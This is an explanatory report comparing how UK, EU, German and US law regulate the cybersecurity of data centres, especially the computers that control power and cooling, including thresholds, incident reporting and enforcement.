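Under Part 4 of the Bill, the government could direct a data centre operator to take particular action if a threat to network and information systems poses a risk to national security. The operator would have to put the direction ahead of its other duties under the regime. Ofcom would monitor compliance, and the government could also direct Ofcom.

A direction might require operators to disconnect remote access to a make of cooling controller that a hostile state was exploiting. Under the ordinary duty, each operator would decide for itself whether disconnection was proportionate. The UK government says directions must be targeted and proportionate, and presents them as a response to imminent threats.

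During the Lords stage, the government proposed amendments in August to widen the description of this power to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests" and to add new directions about vendors, according to the UK Parliament. On 19 October it tabled another amendment, about AI-related cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the October proposals would also restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Operators worried about who might receive their incident reports have some reason to welcome this restriction.

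### The Cyber Assessment Framework

"Appropriate and proportionate" is too vague to inspect against, so British regulators commonly use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework to make it concrete. The framework describes results that an organisation should achieve and mostly leaves the choice of products and methods to the organisation. Its four objectives are managing security risk, protecting against cyber attack, detecting attacks, and minimising the impact of incidents. Each objective is divided into more specific outcomes, which an assessor grades as achieved, not achieved or, in many cases, partially achieved by comparing the organisation's work against written indicators of good practice.

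The framework applies the same outcomes to operational technology (OT) as to office computers. An organisation should keep an inventory of the equipment that its essential function depends on, and record dependencies on supporting infrastructure such as power and cooling. Providing power and cooling is the core of a data centre operator's business, whereas most organisations rely on someone else's building for them.

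In a plant room, the other outcomes would roughly mean that the operator separates the building management system from the office network and the open internet. It would control who can log in, including the chiller manufacturer's technicians, and remove their access when the contract ends. It would fix known weaknesses, or limit the harm they can do if no patch exists. It would also watch for unusual commands, keep a safe copy of the controllers' settings, and practise restoring them.

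Such outcomes allow compensating controls on old equipment, though two assessors may disagree about whether a particular firewall is enough. An operator can also get a good assessment result if it leaves the controller out of its inventory. This is a real risk where the IT department fills in the assessment and a facilities contractor runs the cooling.

Ofcom is likely to use the framework, since Ofgem and other regulators under the NIS Regulations already do, but this is not settled. Neither clause 4 nor the government's factsheet on data centres mentions the framework, and the factsheet says only that the statutory code will guide assessments. The UK government includes version 4.0 of the framework in a list of guidance that the NCSC offers to organisations, but this does not make it binding on data centres. A regulator that uses the framework can choose a profile, meaning the grades it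 expects from companies in its sector, and so ask more of a large operator than of a small one. Operators would learn more about their OT duties from a profile written for data centres than from anything in the Bill.

### Is a megawatt a measure of importance?

A data centre's electrical capacity is a poor guide to what would happen if the site failed. An MP on the Commons committee accepted that capacity was an attractive trigger because it was measurable, but told Narayan that "capacity is not the same as criticality". A large site used only as a backup may pose less risk to the country than a small one on which many services depend.

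The capacity thresholds can cover unimportant sites and miss important ones. A 5-megawatt colocation site full of video-game servers would have duties, while a 0.8-megawatt site that handled ambulance dispatch for a whole region might have none. Covering the unimportant site wastes some money, though its operator should be able to do less, because the duty is only to take proportionate measures. Missing the important site is worse, because nothing in the thresholds would correct the error.

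Narayan accepted the point in part. He called capacity a proxy, and said that if a data centre below the threshold supplied essential services, the Bill's rules on critical suppliers would cover it "in part". He also said the thresholds were set to cover the data centres whose disruption could do the most damage, without burdening smaller operators. That aim is reasonable, but he offered no evidence in the exchange that damage rises with capacity. In 2023, his department had leaned against exempting small sites.

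Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed a more direct remedy in August. Her amendment would have kept the megawatt thresholds, but also treated a data centre of any load as meeting the threshold if Ofcom considered an incident there likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in any part of the UK. Ofcom would have had to consider, in particular, the data centre's customers and how closely it was connected with essential services.

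The Lords committee had moved past clause 4 by 4 September, when its third list of amendments began at clause 37. That list covers only remaining business, so it does not show what peers decided about the proposal. The proposal was harder to pass at this stage because the Bill was in Grand Committee, which holds no votes and can change a bill only if nobody present objects. Peers usually withdraw an amendment there if the government opposes it, but they can bring it back at a later stage.

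The amendment may matter less than it seems, because Ofcom could probably bring the ambulance site under the Bill without it. The Bill extends to data centres the regulator's existing power to designate companies below the threshold, and clause 13 explicitly requires operators designated this way to register. Narayan did not mention this power in his reply about capacity, although it is a better answer to the objection than the rules on critical suppliers.

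The existing test still differs from Baroness Kidron's. It is based on disruption to the essential service, which for this sector means the provision of a data centre, while hers is based on harm to the economy and society. If a small data centre loses its cooling, the national supply of data centre space hardly changes, even if ambulances stop running as a result. A company resisting designation could therefore argue that the existing power does not cover it, an argument her wording would have ruled out.

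Under either power, Ofcom would still need to find the small sites that matter. Operators below the threshold do not have to register, so Ofcom would have to learn about them from the hospitals, banks and emergency services that use them. Some of those organisations buy computing from a cloud or software company and may not know which data centre it runs in.

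## What does the EU's NIS2 directive require of data centre services?

The European Union's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, is a law of the kind that the UK is still debating. The consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), lists data centre service providers among its "sectors of high criticality", alongside energy, health and drinking water. NIS2 replaced a 2016 directive that the UK had implemented through the NIS Regulations, so EU and UK law use similar terms. Their definitions of a network and information system are nearly the same, and a coolant pump's controller meets the EU definition for the same reasons as under UK law.

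NIS2 is a directive, so member states must put its requirements into national law, and companies get their duties from those laws. Member states had to apply them from 18 October 2024. The European Commission has also issued a regulation for data centres and a few other digital businesses. It applies directly in every member state and contains most of the detail on power and cooling.

### What counts as a data centre service

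Article 6 defines a data centre service as one that covers structures dedicated to housing, connecting and operating IT and network equipment, "together with all the facilities and infrastructures for power distribution and environmental control". To meet the UK Bill's definition, a building needs to provide only one kind of supporting infrastructure. Cooling is part of the regulated service under both definitions.

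The definition mentions power distribution but not generation. An operator would gain little by arguing that its diesel generators therefore fall outside the definition, because the Commission's regulation deals with emergency power separately. A site with its own gas turbines might also come under NIS2 as an electricity producer, a category on the directive's energy list.

The main exclusion, in recital 35 (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*), covers "in-house corporate data centres" that an organisation owns and operates for its own use. A recital explains a law and guides the courts but creates no rule by itself. This one fits the articles well enough, since a company that houses only its own computers is not providing a service to anyone.

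The exclusion matters less for owners that NIS2 covers for another reason. A large hospital group has duties as a healthcare provider, and these extend to the systems it uses for its own operations, including the cooling controls in its computer rooms. The Commission's detailed rules on utilities apply only to certain digital businesses, so a hospital failure like the one at Guy's and St Thomas' would come under NIS2's general duty instead. A company in a sector that NIS2 does not list would have no duty under the directive, however large its data centre. The UK Bill would cover such a site if it were 10 megawatts or more.

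Recital 35 also distinguishes data centres from cloud computing, which has its own entry in the directive. A cloud company that runs its own buildings must protect them as part of its cloud service. The recital is less clear about a company, such as an AI developer, that leases a building for its own use and runs the plant itself, because the company operates the data centre but does not own it.

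### Company size instead of megawatts

NIS2 decides which data centre providers to regulate by the size of the company. It borrows the ceilings in the EU's standard definition of small and medium-sized enterprises, and sorts the providers above the lower ceiling into two classes:

| | Important entity | Essential entity |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centre provider | At least 50 staff, or turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million | At least 250 staff, or turnover above €50 million and balance sheet above €43 million |
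| Supervision | After evidence of a possible breach | At any time, including random checks and regular audits |
| Maximum fine must be at least | €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Temporary ban on the chief executive | No | Yes, if other measures fail |

The two classes have the same security and reporting duties.

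Suppose an independent company has 20 staff, a turnover of €7 million and one 4-megawatt colocation site in a building worth €40 million. It would normally have no duties under NIS2, because its turnover and headcount keep it below the size test. In Britain, the same site would be well above the Bill's 1-megawatt threshold. A hosting company with 300 staff and a single 0.6-megawatt hall is an essential entity under NIS2 but falls below the British threshold.

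Staff numbers are a poor measure for this industry, because a few dozen people can run a building full of very expensive equipment. A company normally has to count the staff and turnover of the businesses that control it towards the ceilings. If an investment fund with large holdings bought the 4-megawatt site, its operator might therefore take on new duties even if the plant stayed the same. Member states may relax this rule where the smaller company is sufficiently independent.

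NIS2 also covers some providers regardless of size. A member state can include a provider if it is the country's only provider of an essential service, if its failure could significantly affect public safety or health or create a significant systemic risk, or if it is particularly important to a region or sector. A small data centre that handled ambulance dispatch would meet the public safety test. Baroness Kidron's amendment to the UK Bill proposed a similar test. As in Britain, the authorities must first find out that a small site is important.

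### Which country supervises the site

A data centre provider answers to the member state where it has its "main establishment", whereas a factory usually answers to the country it stands in. Article 26 defines the main establishment as the place where the provider mostly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If no such place exists in the EU, it is where the provider carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the establishment with the most employees. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in one of the EU countries it serves, and that country supervises it.

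This suits online services better than buildings. If a colocation company makes its security decisions in Dublin and runs data halls in Frankfurt and Madrid, Ireland supervises all of them. German officials can inspect the chillers in Frankfurt under NIS2 only if Ireland asks for help, and only within the limits of its request. The company benefits from dealing with a single regulator, but that regulator may be far from the power and cooling equipment it supervises.

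The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, keeps a register of these providers. Each must give its name, contact details, internet address ranges, the addresses of its legal establishments and the countries it serves. As under the UK Bill, providers don't have to give the capacity of each data centre or name the company that maintains its cooling.

### Boards, risk measures and fines

Under Article 20, a company's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must ensure that these managers can be held liable if the company breaches the security duty, and require them to take training. NIS2 leaves the form of liability to national law, so a director's liability varies between countries. By contrast, the UK Bill as introduced provided for fines only on companies.

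Article 21 requires providers to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the security risks to the systems they use for their operations or services. The measures must include at least ten items, among them risk analysis, incident handling, backups, supply chain security, access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. Authorities must consider the company's size, its exposure to risk, and the likely social and economic effects of an incident when they judge what is proportionate.

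The article also requires an "all-hazards approach" that protects network and information systems "and the physical environment of those systems". This wording makes the worn-out condenser an easier case than it was under the UK Bill, where the difficulty was that a condenser processes no data. Under NIS2 the condenser doesn't need to be a computer system, because it cools the room, which is the physical environment of the provider's own network equipment and controllers.

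Member states may set maximum fines above the amounts in Article 34, but not below them. Authorities can also issue binding instructions, order an essential entity to act on an audit, and appoint an officer to monitor it for a time. If an essential entity still does not comply, the authority can ask the relevant court or other body to suspend its chief executive from managerial work until the entity complies.

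### What the Commission's regulation requires of power and cooling

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns the ten items in Article 21 into specific requirements. Its annex, available from Springlex as *Technical and methodological requirements referred to in Article 2 of this Regulation* (2024), has thirteen chapters, the last of which covers physical and environmental security.

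Point 13.1 requires a provider to prevent the failure of "supporting utilities" from damaging its systems or interrupting their operation. Utilities here include electricity, water, ventilation and air conditioning. Where appropriate, the provider must:

- protect its facilities from power cuts and other utility failures
- consider duplicate supplies
- protect electricity and telecommunications from interception and damage
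- arrange emergency supplies, such as fuel for generators
- monitor, maintain and test the supplies that its systems need, including temperature and humidity control

Point 13.2 covers fire, flood, sabotage and similar threats. The provider must set minimum and maximum thresholds for environmental conditions, monitor those conditions and alert the right staff when a reading falls outside the limits. At Guy's, for example, this would have meant deciding in advance who should respond, and how, if a room reached 26°C. Point 13.3 requires security perimeters, controlled entry and continuous monitoring for intruders around areas that hold network and information systems "and other associated assets". Under that wording, a provider would find it hard to justify locking the server hall but leaving the plant room open.

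These rules are much more specific than anything in the UK Bill, but the words "where appropriate" leave providers some choice. Under the Commission's recitals, a provider that considers a requirement inappropriate or not feasible should document its reasons. On cooling, the recitals contain only a suggestion that data centre providers "could consider adequate, continuous and redundant air conditioning systems". A provider with a single chiller would therefore not automatically be in breach, though it would need a good explanation.

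### Do the rules cover the controllers?

The annex does not mention operational technology (OT), industrial control systems or building management systems. Chapter 13 treats air conditioning much like the water supply, as something that must keep working, and contains no requirement about who can log in to the chiller.

This gives an operator only a weak argument that its cooling plant is a utility, not part of its network and information systems, and that it need only keep the plant running. The directive's definition of those systems covers any programmed device that processes digital data, and Article 21 covers every such system that the provider uses to deliver its service. A provider must also prevent interruptions from utility failure whatever the cause, including an attack on a cooling controller.

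If the controllers are network and information systems, the rest of the annex applies to them. Some of its requirements address common weaknesses in plant rooms quite directly:

| Weakness | What the annex requires | How much choice the operator has |
|---|---|---|
| The chiller manufacturer has a permanent remote connection | Service providers may connect only after an authorisation request and for a set period | Little, beyond the length of the period |
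| The building management system shares the office network | Systems critical to operation or safety must sit in secured zones, with only necessary traffic between zones | The zones follow the operator's own risk assessment |
| All the technicians use one login | Shared identities need a business or operational reason, explicit approval and documentation | The operator judges whether the reason is good enough |
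| A controller cannot be restarted for a security patch | The operator must patch within a reasonable time, or take additional measures | It may refuse a patch that would do more harm than good, if it records why |
| Nobody has listed the pump controllers | The operator must keep a complete inventory of the systems and assets that support its services | It chooses the level of detail |

The patching rule suits old equipment well, because it allows compensating controls such as a firewall. The purchasing rules are harder to meet. For components critical to security, the provider's buying process must include requirements for security updates throughout the product's life, or for its replacement when support ends. A cooling controller may stay in service for longer than its manufacturer will promise updates. (The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, places duties on the manufacturers themselves.)

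The annex also requires the provider's contracts with its direct suppliers to cover, where appropriate, security requirements, background checks, subcontracting, the right to audit and prompt notice of incidents. Such terms would help with the arrangement at Guy's and St Thomas', where one company used another to service the air conditioning.

The law therefore covers the controllers by implication, without naming them. An inspector could work through every chapter of the annex, checking the generators, fuel contract and temperature alarms, then the firewalls and passwords on the office network, and never ask about the password on the chiller. A sentence naming building management systems would have made this much less likely. The UK government's 2023 consultation paper listed these systems.

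### What ENISA's guidance adds

ENISA published its advice on the regulation, *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025), in June 2025 after a public consultation. It goes through the annex point by point, with suggestions and examples of evidence that a company might show an inspector. The guidance is not binding, and it warns that a national authority that demanded all the listed evidence would be taking "a very strict approach to supervision".

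The advice on utilities lists cooling water, gas, ventilation and power as things to include in the risk assessment, and suggests batteries, diesel generators, redundant cooling and spare parts. It also recommends simulating a total power failure when testing generators. This is a better test than only starting the generator, because it also tests the transfer switch and shows what happens to the chillers while they have no power.

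Its chapter on physical security gives no advice on securing the computers that control this equipment. The chapter on network segmentation mentions OT in a footnote, which lists "OT network" as one of several names organisations use for their operational network. The footnote implies that the segmentation rules can apply to an OT network, but it doesn't explain how to apply them to a chiller.

Some of the general advice would still help in a plant room. Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest keeping a list of network devices that cannot receive security patches, approving and logging all remote maintenance, and isolating machines that cannot run protective software. They also propose weekly scans for new vulnerabilities and, ideally, tools that discover equipment on the network automatically. Such tools are routine in an office, but sending unexpected traffic to an old controller can make it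 stop responding, so following this advice too literally might cause an outage.

### When a provider must report an incident

Article 23 sets three deadlines for reporting a significant incident. The provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The provider sends these to the national incident response team or the regulator, which should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible. According to the European Commission, a provider becomes "aware" once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. An unusual temperature reading alone does not start the 24-hour and 72-hour periods, but the provider must investigate it promptly.

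The EU, unlike the UK, has already set criteria for a significant data centre incident. They are in Article 8 of the Implementing Regulation, which appears as Springlex's *Significant incidents with regard to data centre service providers* (2024). An incident is significant if it meets any one of them:

- the service of a data centre is completely unavailable
- its availability is limited for more than one hour
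- a suspected malicious act compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to the service
- someone compromises physical access to the data centre

Complete unavailability has no minimum duration, so a total loss of power for two minutes counts, although planned maintenance doesn't. Other criteria, which apply to all the digital businesses the regulation covers, include financial loss, serious harm to health, and malicious access capable of causing severe disruption.

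The provider would probably have to report the set-point attack described earlier, even though an engineer caught it before the servers got warm and no customer lost anything. This is because the set point is data related to the service, and someone changed it maliciously. The European Commission also regards it as a significant incident when an intruder secretly gains access in order to cause disruption later. The EU rules are clearer here than the UK Bill, under which the duty to report depends on whether the change "could have had" a significant impact.

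By contrast, a provider may not have to report an accidental failure. Suppose a technician enters the wrong set point and the hall overheats for 40 minutes, slowing some servers but stopping none. Availability has been limited for less than an hour, so the provider need not report the incident unless it meets one of the other criteria. Nor must it report a generator that fails its monthly test while the grid is working. Providers may report such near misses voluntarily, and doing so brings them no extra obligations under NIS2. Even so, regulators will probably hear about fewer faults, and fewer cases in which backup systems worked, than under the UK Bill.

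"Limited" availability is hard to apply to a building. The Commission says a service has limited availability when it is considerably slower than usual or lacks some of its functions, such as chat or image search. A data centre tenant usually pays for two separate power paths. If one fails for a day, the servers keep running, but the tenant loses the protection of the second path. It is arguable whether this limits the service, and that determines whether the regulator is told about a site that is one fault away from an outage.

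### Why the critical infrastructure directive mostly leaves data centres out

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 sounds more relevant than NIS2. It requires each member state to identify the organisations that provide its essential services. Those organisations must assess the risks they face, protect their premises, plan for recovery and report disruptions. Digital infrastructure is one of the directive's sectors, so a government can identify a data centre company as a critical entity.

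However, Article 8 of that directive exempts digital infrastructure, banking and financial market infrastructure from its main duties and from its supervision and enforcement rules. The EU's legislators reasoned that other laws already imposed equivalent duties on these sectors. For data centres, that law is NIS2, which covers physical hazards as well as cyber attacks. Without the exemption, an operator could have had to report the same flooded plant room to two regulators. Member states may still impose stricter national rules.

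The exemption probably reduces protection very little, because the Commission's annex already covers perimeters, emergency fuel, background checks and recovery plans, which are much the same subjects as the exempted duties. Identification as a critical entity does have one real effect on a data centre company, which is that the company becomes an essential entity under NIS2 whatever its size. The status therefore creates duties, unlike the UK's 2024 designation, but those duties come from NIS2 rather than from the law that confers the status.

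In April 2026 the Commission took Bulgaria, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to the EU's Court of Justice for being slow to put the resilience directive into national law, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU*.

### Germany adds a megawatt test

NIS2 sets a minimum standard that Article 5 allows member states to exceed, as Germany has done for large data centres. Germany's implementing law took effect on 6 December 2025, more than a year late, and rewrote the Act that governs the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority.

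The German law keeps the EU's two size classes but adds a stricter category, operators of "critical facilities", which Germany had regulated for years before NIS2. An ordinance sets the thresholds. When the new law took effect, a colocation data centre counted as critical if its contractually agreed power was at least 3.5 megawatts. This differs from both descriptions of the UK threshold. Under the German test, a new contract can make a site critical even if its equipment stays the same.

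Operators of critical facilities belong to the higher NIS2 class regardless of company size. The 4-megawatt site with 20 staff, which fell below the EU's size test, would therefore have full duties in Germany if its contracts covered all 4 megawatts. Germany in effect tests both the size of the company and the size of the site, and a company is covered if it meets either test.

Operators have substantial extra duties. They must use systems that detect attacks by automatically collecting and analysing data from running equipment. They must prove their compliance to the BSI every three years, for example through an audit, whereas NIS2 lets the authority decide when to audit a company. They must also accept more expensive security measures, unless the cost is disproportionate to the consequences of a failure. When they register, they must identify the facility itself to the BSI, which neither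 ENISA's register nor the UK Bill's form requires.

Attack detection could make the most difference in the plant room. The duty covers the IT systems, components and processes that are essential to the facility's functioning, which on that wording includes a main chiller's controller. An operator that monitored only its office network would struggle to justify this in an audit. However, like the Commission's annex, the Act does not name cooling controls, so their inclusion is a matter of interpretation.

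It is less clear how far Germany can enforce the extra duties against a company that takes its security decisions elsewhere in the EU. Article 5 permits stricter national rules, but Article 26 gives supervision of data centre providers to the country of their main establishment. A foreign operator in Frankfurt could try to use Article 26 to resist Germany's stricter rules.

### How many countries have acted

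By July 2026, 23 of the 27 member states had apparently notified the Commission of complete national laws, though notification doesn't show how well they enforce them. That count assumes the only countries missing were Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands, which the Commission referred to the Court of Justice on 8 July, asking for lump-sum fines and daily penalties, according to MLex's *NIS2 transposition failures by four countries are referred to top EU court* (2026). The Commission had opened proceedings against 23 countries in November 2024 and still had 19 on its list in May 2025, according to compliancehub.wiki, so most of them finished between then and July 2026.

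The EU's largest data centre markets are usually taken to be Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and all but Frankfurt are in one of the four late countries. Ireland's law was still a draft bill in July, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026), and *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the country still faced sanctions in late August. Because of the main establishment rule, the delay also affects sites abroad. A company that takes its security decisions in Dublin has an Irish regulator for its halls in Frankfurt, and that regulator lacks a complete national law to enforce.

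The Commission's regulation fills only part of this gap. It is binding in every member state, so a data centre in Dublin already has detailed requirements for its utilities. But the regulation only specifies the measures that NIS2 requires member states to impose, and it contains no fines or inspection powers. Under settled EU law, a government cannot enforce a directive against a private company before passing a national law to implement it. An Irish operator that ignored the requirements could therefore argue that nobody can yet penalise it under NIS2.

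The Commission is meanwhile trying to simplify the rules. In November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus", which would let companies report an incident once, through a portal run by ENISA, to satisfy several EU laws. On 20 January 2026 it proposed targeted amendments to make NIS2 clearer, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve both proposals. In June 2026 EUR-Lex still listed the December 2022 text as the current version of the directive.

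The January proposal would also change which data centre companies face routine inspection. It would create a class of "small mid-cap" companies, with fewer than 750 staff and turnover or assets below set limits, and treat them as important entities instead of essential ones. A colocation company with 300 staff could then have the same duties to secure its cooling controls as it does now, but the regulator would normally inspect it only after receiving evidence of a problem.

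## How does the United States treat data centers, and which rules bind their power and cooling systems?

The United States has no equivalent of NIS2 or the UK Bill. As of December 2026, no federal law requires data centre operators as a group to secure the computers that control power and cooling. Some operators have duties for other reasons, for example because they sell services to the government or own a power plant. The most detailed new rules, which are not yet in force, are meant to protect the grid from data centres and would cover sites that draw enough electricity to disturb it.

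### Sixteen sectors and their lead agencies

American policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, healthcare, communications and information technology. According to *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, the official test is whether losing a sector's assets would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

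Each sector has a lead agency, usually the department that already deals with the industry. The Department of Energy leads on energy, for example, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads on information technology and communications. It is also the national coordinator for all 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*.

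Presidents have shaped this system mainly by directive. Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) set out the 16 sectors and their lead agencies in 2013. Joe Biden replaced it in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which kept the sectors and directed agencies to work towards minimum security requirements. Because these directives are instructions to officials, a president can use one to have CISA study data centres, but not to make a company change the passwords on its cooling equipment. An agency can require that only if Congress has given it the power to do so.

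NSM-22 may not last. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* reports that the Trump administration was reconsidering the memorandum, with updates expected in May 2026. It adds that the administration's strategy favours lighter regulation over federal standards. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* still described NSM-22 as the governing framework.

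### Where data centres fit

The United States does not treat data centres as a critical infrastructure sector of their own. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2026, the retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery described them as "components of the communications and information technology sectors" (Montgomery (2026)). The American Security Project, however, writes that the industry lacks a designation and that no federal agency is responsible for analysing its risks or leading the response to an attack. Both descriptions can be right, because CISA leads the two sectors that data centres usually fall into, but no agency is specifically responsible for them. Representative Andy Ogles made the same complaint at the April hearing, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

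The boundaries between sectors are also uncertain. A colocation company might see itself as a landlord, which would put it closer to commercial property than to information technology. A bank's enterprise data centre presumably belongs with financial services, where the Treasury is the lead agency. Different agencies could therefore be responsible for two identical cooling plants.

Most changes in 2025 and 2026 concerned how officials and companies talk to each other. They used to meet in coordinating bodies that allowed confidential discussion, but the administration eliminated that framework in 2025. Experts and infrastructure operators criticized the decision, and the administration proposed a new framework only in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). In September, CISA was still setting up the new structure while trying to fill hundreds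 of vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to identify, through CISA, the data centres "that should be treated as critical infrastructure". Choosing individual sites would avoid the UK Bill's reliance on megawatts, but CISA would still have to find out what runs in each building.

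### What sector membership requires

Being in a critical infrastructure sector does not by itself oblige a company to secure anything. Electricity and water have both been listed as critical sectors for more than twenty years, but water utilities have much lighter duties. Large power companies must follow detailed cyber security standards because Congress passed a law in 2005 that lets a federal regulator approve and enforce them. In 2023 the EPA told states to check water utilities' cyber security during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and trade associations challenged it in court. The water sector's status did not settle whether the EPA had the power to issue that instruction.

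Membership of a critical infrastructure sector does bring data centres help. The Congressional Research Service lists free security services and industry centres that collect and share information about threats. Britain's designation of data centres in 2024 brought similar help.

### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

One federal law does impose a duty on companies because they belong to a critical infrastructure sector. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires them to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CSIS points out that the Act sets no minimum security requirements.

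The duty will not take effect until CISA issues a final rule, which it has repeatedly delayed. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and later planned to publish the final version in May 2026 (Inside Privacy, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*), then in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, when Mascellino reported that CISA had added more technical detail to its incident reporting form (*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

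The 2024 proposal covered any organisation in the 16 sectors that was too large to count as a small business, plus some smaller ones that met sector-specific tests. For data hosting companies, the small-business limit is about $40 million in annual revenue. Most large colocation companies would therefore have to report, unless they could show that they were property companies outside the information technology sector. The final rule may cover a different set of organisations. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, examined CISA's June meetings for signs of what might change. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said that officials gave "a lot of attention" to aligning the rule with existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

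The American definition is clearer about facility controls than the British or European one. It explicitly includes industrial control systems and programmable logic controllers among the information systems that the Act covers, so a pump controller clearly counts.

The test for a reportable incident is narrower. Under the 2024 proposal, an incident generally had to cause real harm, such as a serious effect on operational systems or an interruption of service. If an engineer reversed an intruder's change to a temperature set point before the servers got warm, the operator would probably not have to report it. The proposal made an exception for intruders who got in through a compromised supplier, which could cover a chiller manufacturer's remote connection. Accidents such as the heatwave failure at Guy's and St Thomas' would not have been reportable, because the Act deals with unauthorised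 acts.

CISA would enforce the duty by demanding information, then issuing a subpoena, then referring the company to the Justice Department. This is a slow way to deal with a missed report, and the Act has no fines comparable to the UK Bill's, which can reach 4% of turnover.

### Selling to the federal government

The government can also set security terms as a customer. A company that sells cloud services to federal agencies normally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme. Its standard requirements come from a NIST catalogue of security controls, which includes emergency power, fire protection, and monitoring of temperature and humidity. The provider must therefore show that the data centre it uses can stay powered and cool.

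The requirements on passwords, software changes and remote access apply to systems inside a boundary that the provider draws around its service and the government approves. A building management system run by a landlord may lie outside that boundary. FedRAMP has been moving towards a more automated process since 2025, so the details may change.

A second set of terms covers "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reported in October that rules close to completion would require contractors who hold this information to adopt strict NIST standards and report breaches within 72 hours. Defence contractors already have similar duties.

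These terms do little to protect the equipment in a plant room. NIST wrote its main standard for such information to protect confidentiality, and left out most of the catalogue's requirements on emergency power and temperature because they concern availability. NIST's own advice on operational technology (OT) puts availability ahead of confidentiality. A chiller holds no government documents, so a contractor could comply in full even if anyone on the office network could switch the chiller off.

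Both sets of terms bind the company that signs the contract. If that company rents space in someone else's building, the landlord has only the duties that the lease passes on.

A separate law, the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023, has applied to the government's own data centres. It called for minimum requirements for new facilities, including protection against power failures, intruders and natural disasters. The law was due to expire at the end of September 2026. In June, *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported no sign of a replacement.

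### When on-site generation brings duties

American power companies must follow some of the country's strictest cyber security rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the system and has certified an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write reliability standards. These standards become mandatory once FERC approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

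Today a data centre owner is subject to these standards only if it also owns or operates something else they cover, most often a power plant. Roughly, a plant counts if it connects to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more and has either one generator above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, close to megawatts for this purpose) or a total above 75 MVA. Solar farms and batteries, which connect through power electronics called inverters, have a lower threshold of 20 MVA at 60 kilovolts, according to Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (2025) reports that FERC approved the registration criteria behind this lower threshold in June 2024.

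Many on-site plants are exempt from NERC's generator standards, however. NERC excludes conventional generators on the customer's side of the meter if they supply no more than 75 MVA net to the grid and the site has standby power on regulated terms. A campus could therefore run hundreds of megawatts of gas turbines for its own servers without having to meet those standards.

If a plant counts, its owner must protect the computers whose loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. For most plants of this size, the cyber security duties are fairly basic. The owner must control physical and electronic access, plan for incidents and check contractors' laptops for malware. NERC submitted a stricter version, CIP-003-11, in December 2024, according to the Federal Register (2026). It would tighten controls on remote access.

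These duties cover the turbine controls but not the data hall. An attack that stops the chillers and destroys a training run may not affect the grid. The owner could protect the turbine well, leave the cooling plant next to it unprotected, and still comply.

### Protecting the grid from the data centre

On 22 July 2026 a fault on a 230-kilovolt line disturbed the grid in the territory of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, and data centres across northern Virginia disconnected themselves. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) reports that demand on the PJM network, which serves much of the eastern United States, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. The loss of nearly 3.8 gigawatts was almost twice the capacity of all of Britain's data centres combined. PJM called it the largest such event in its history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*).

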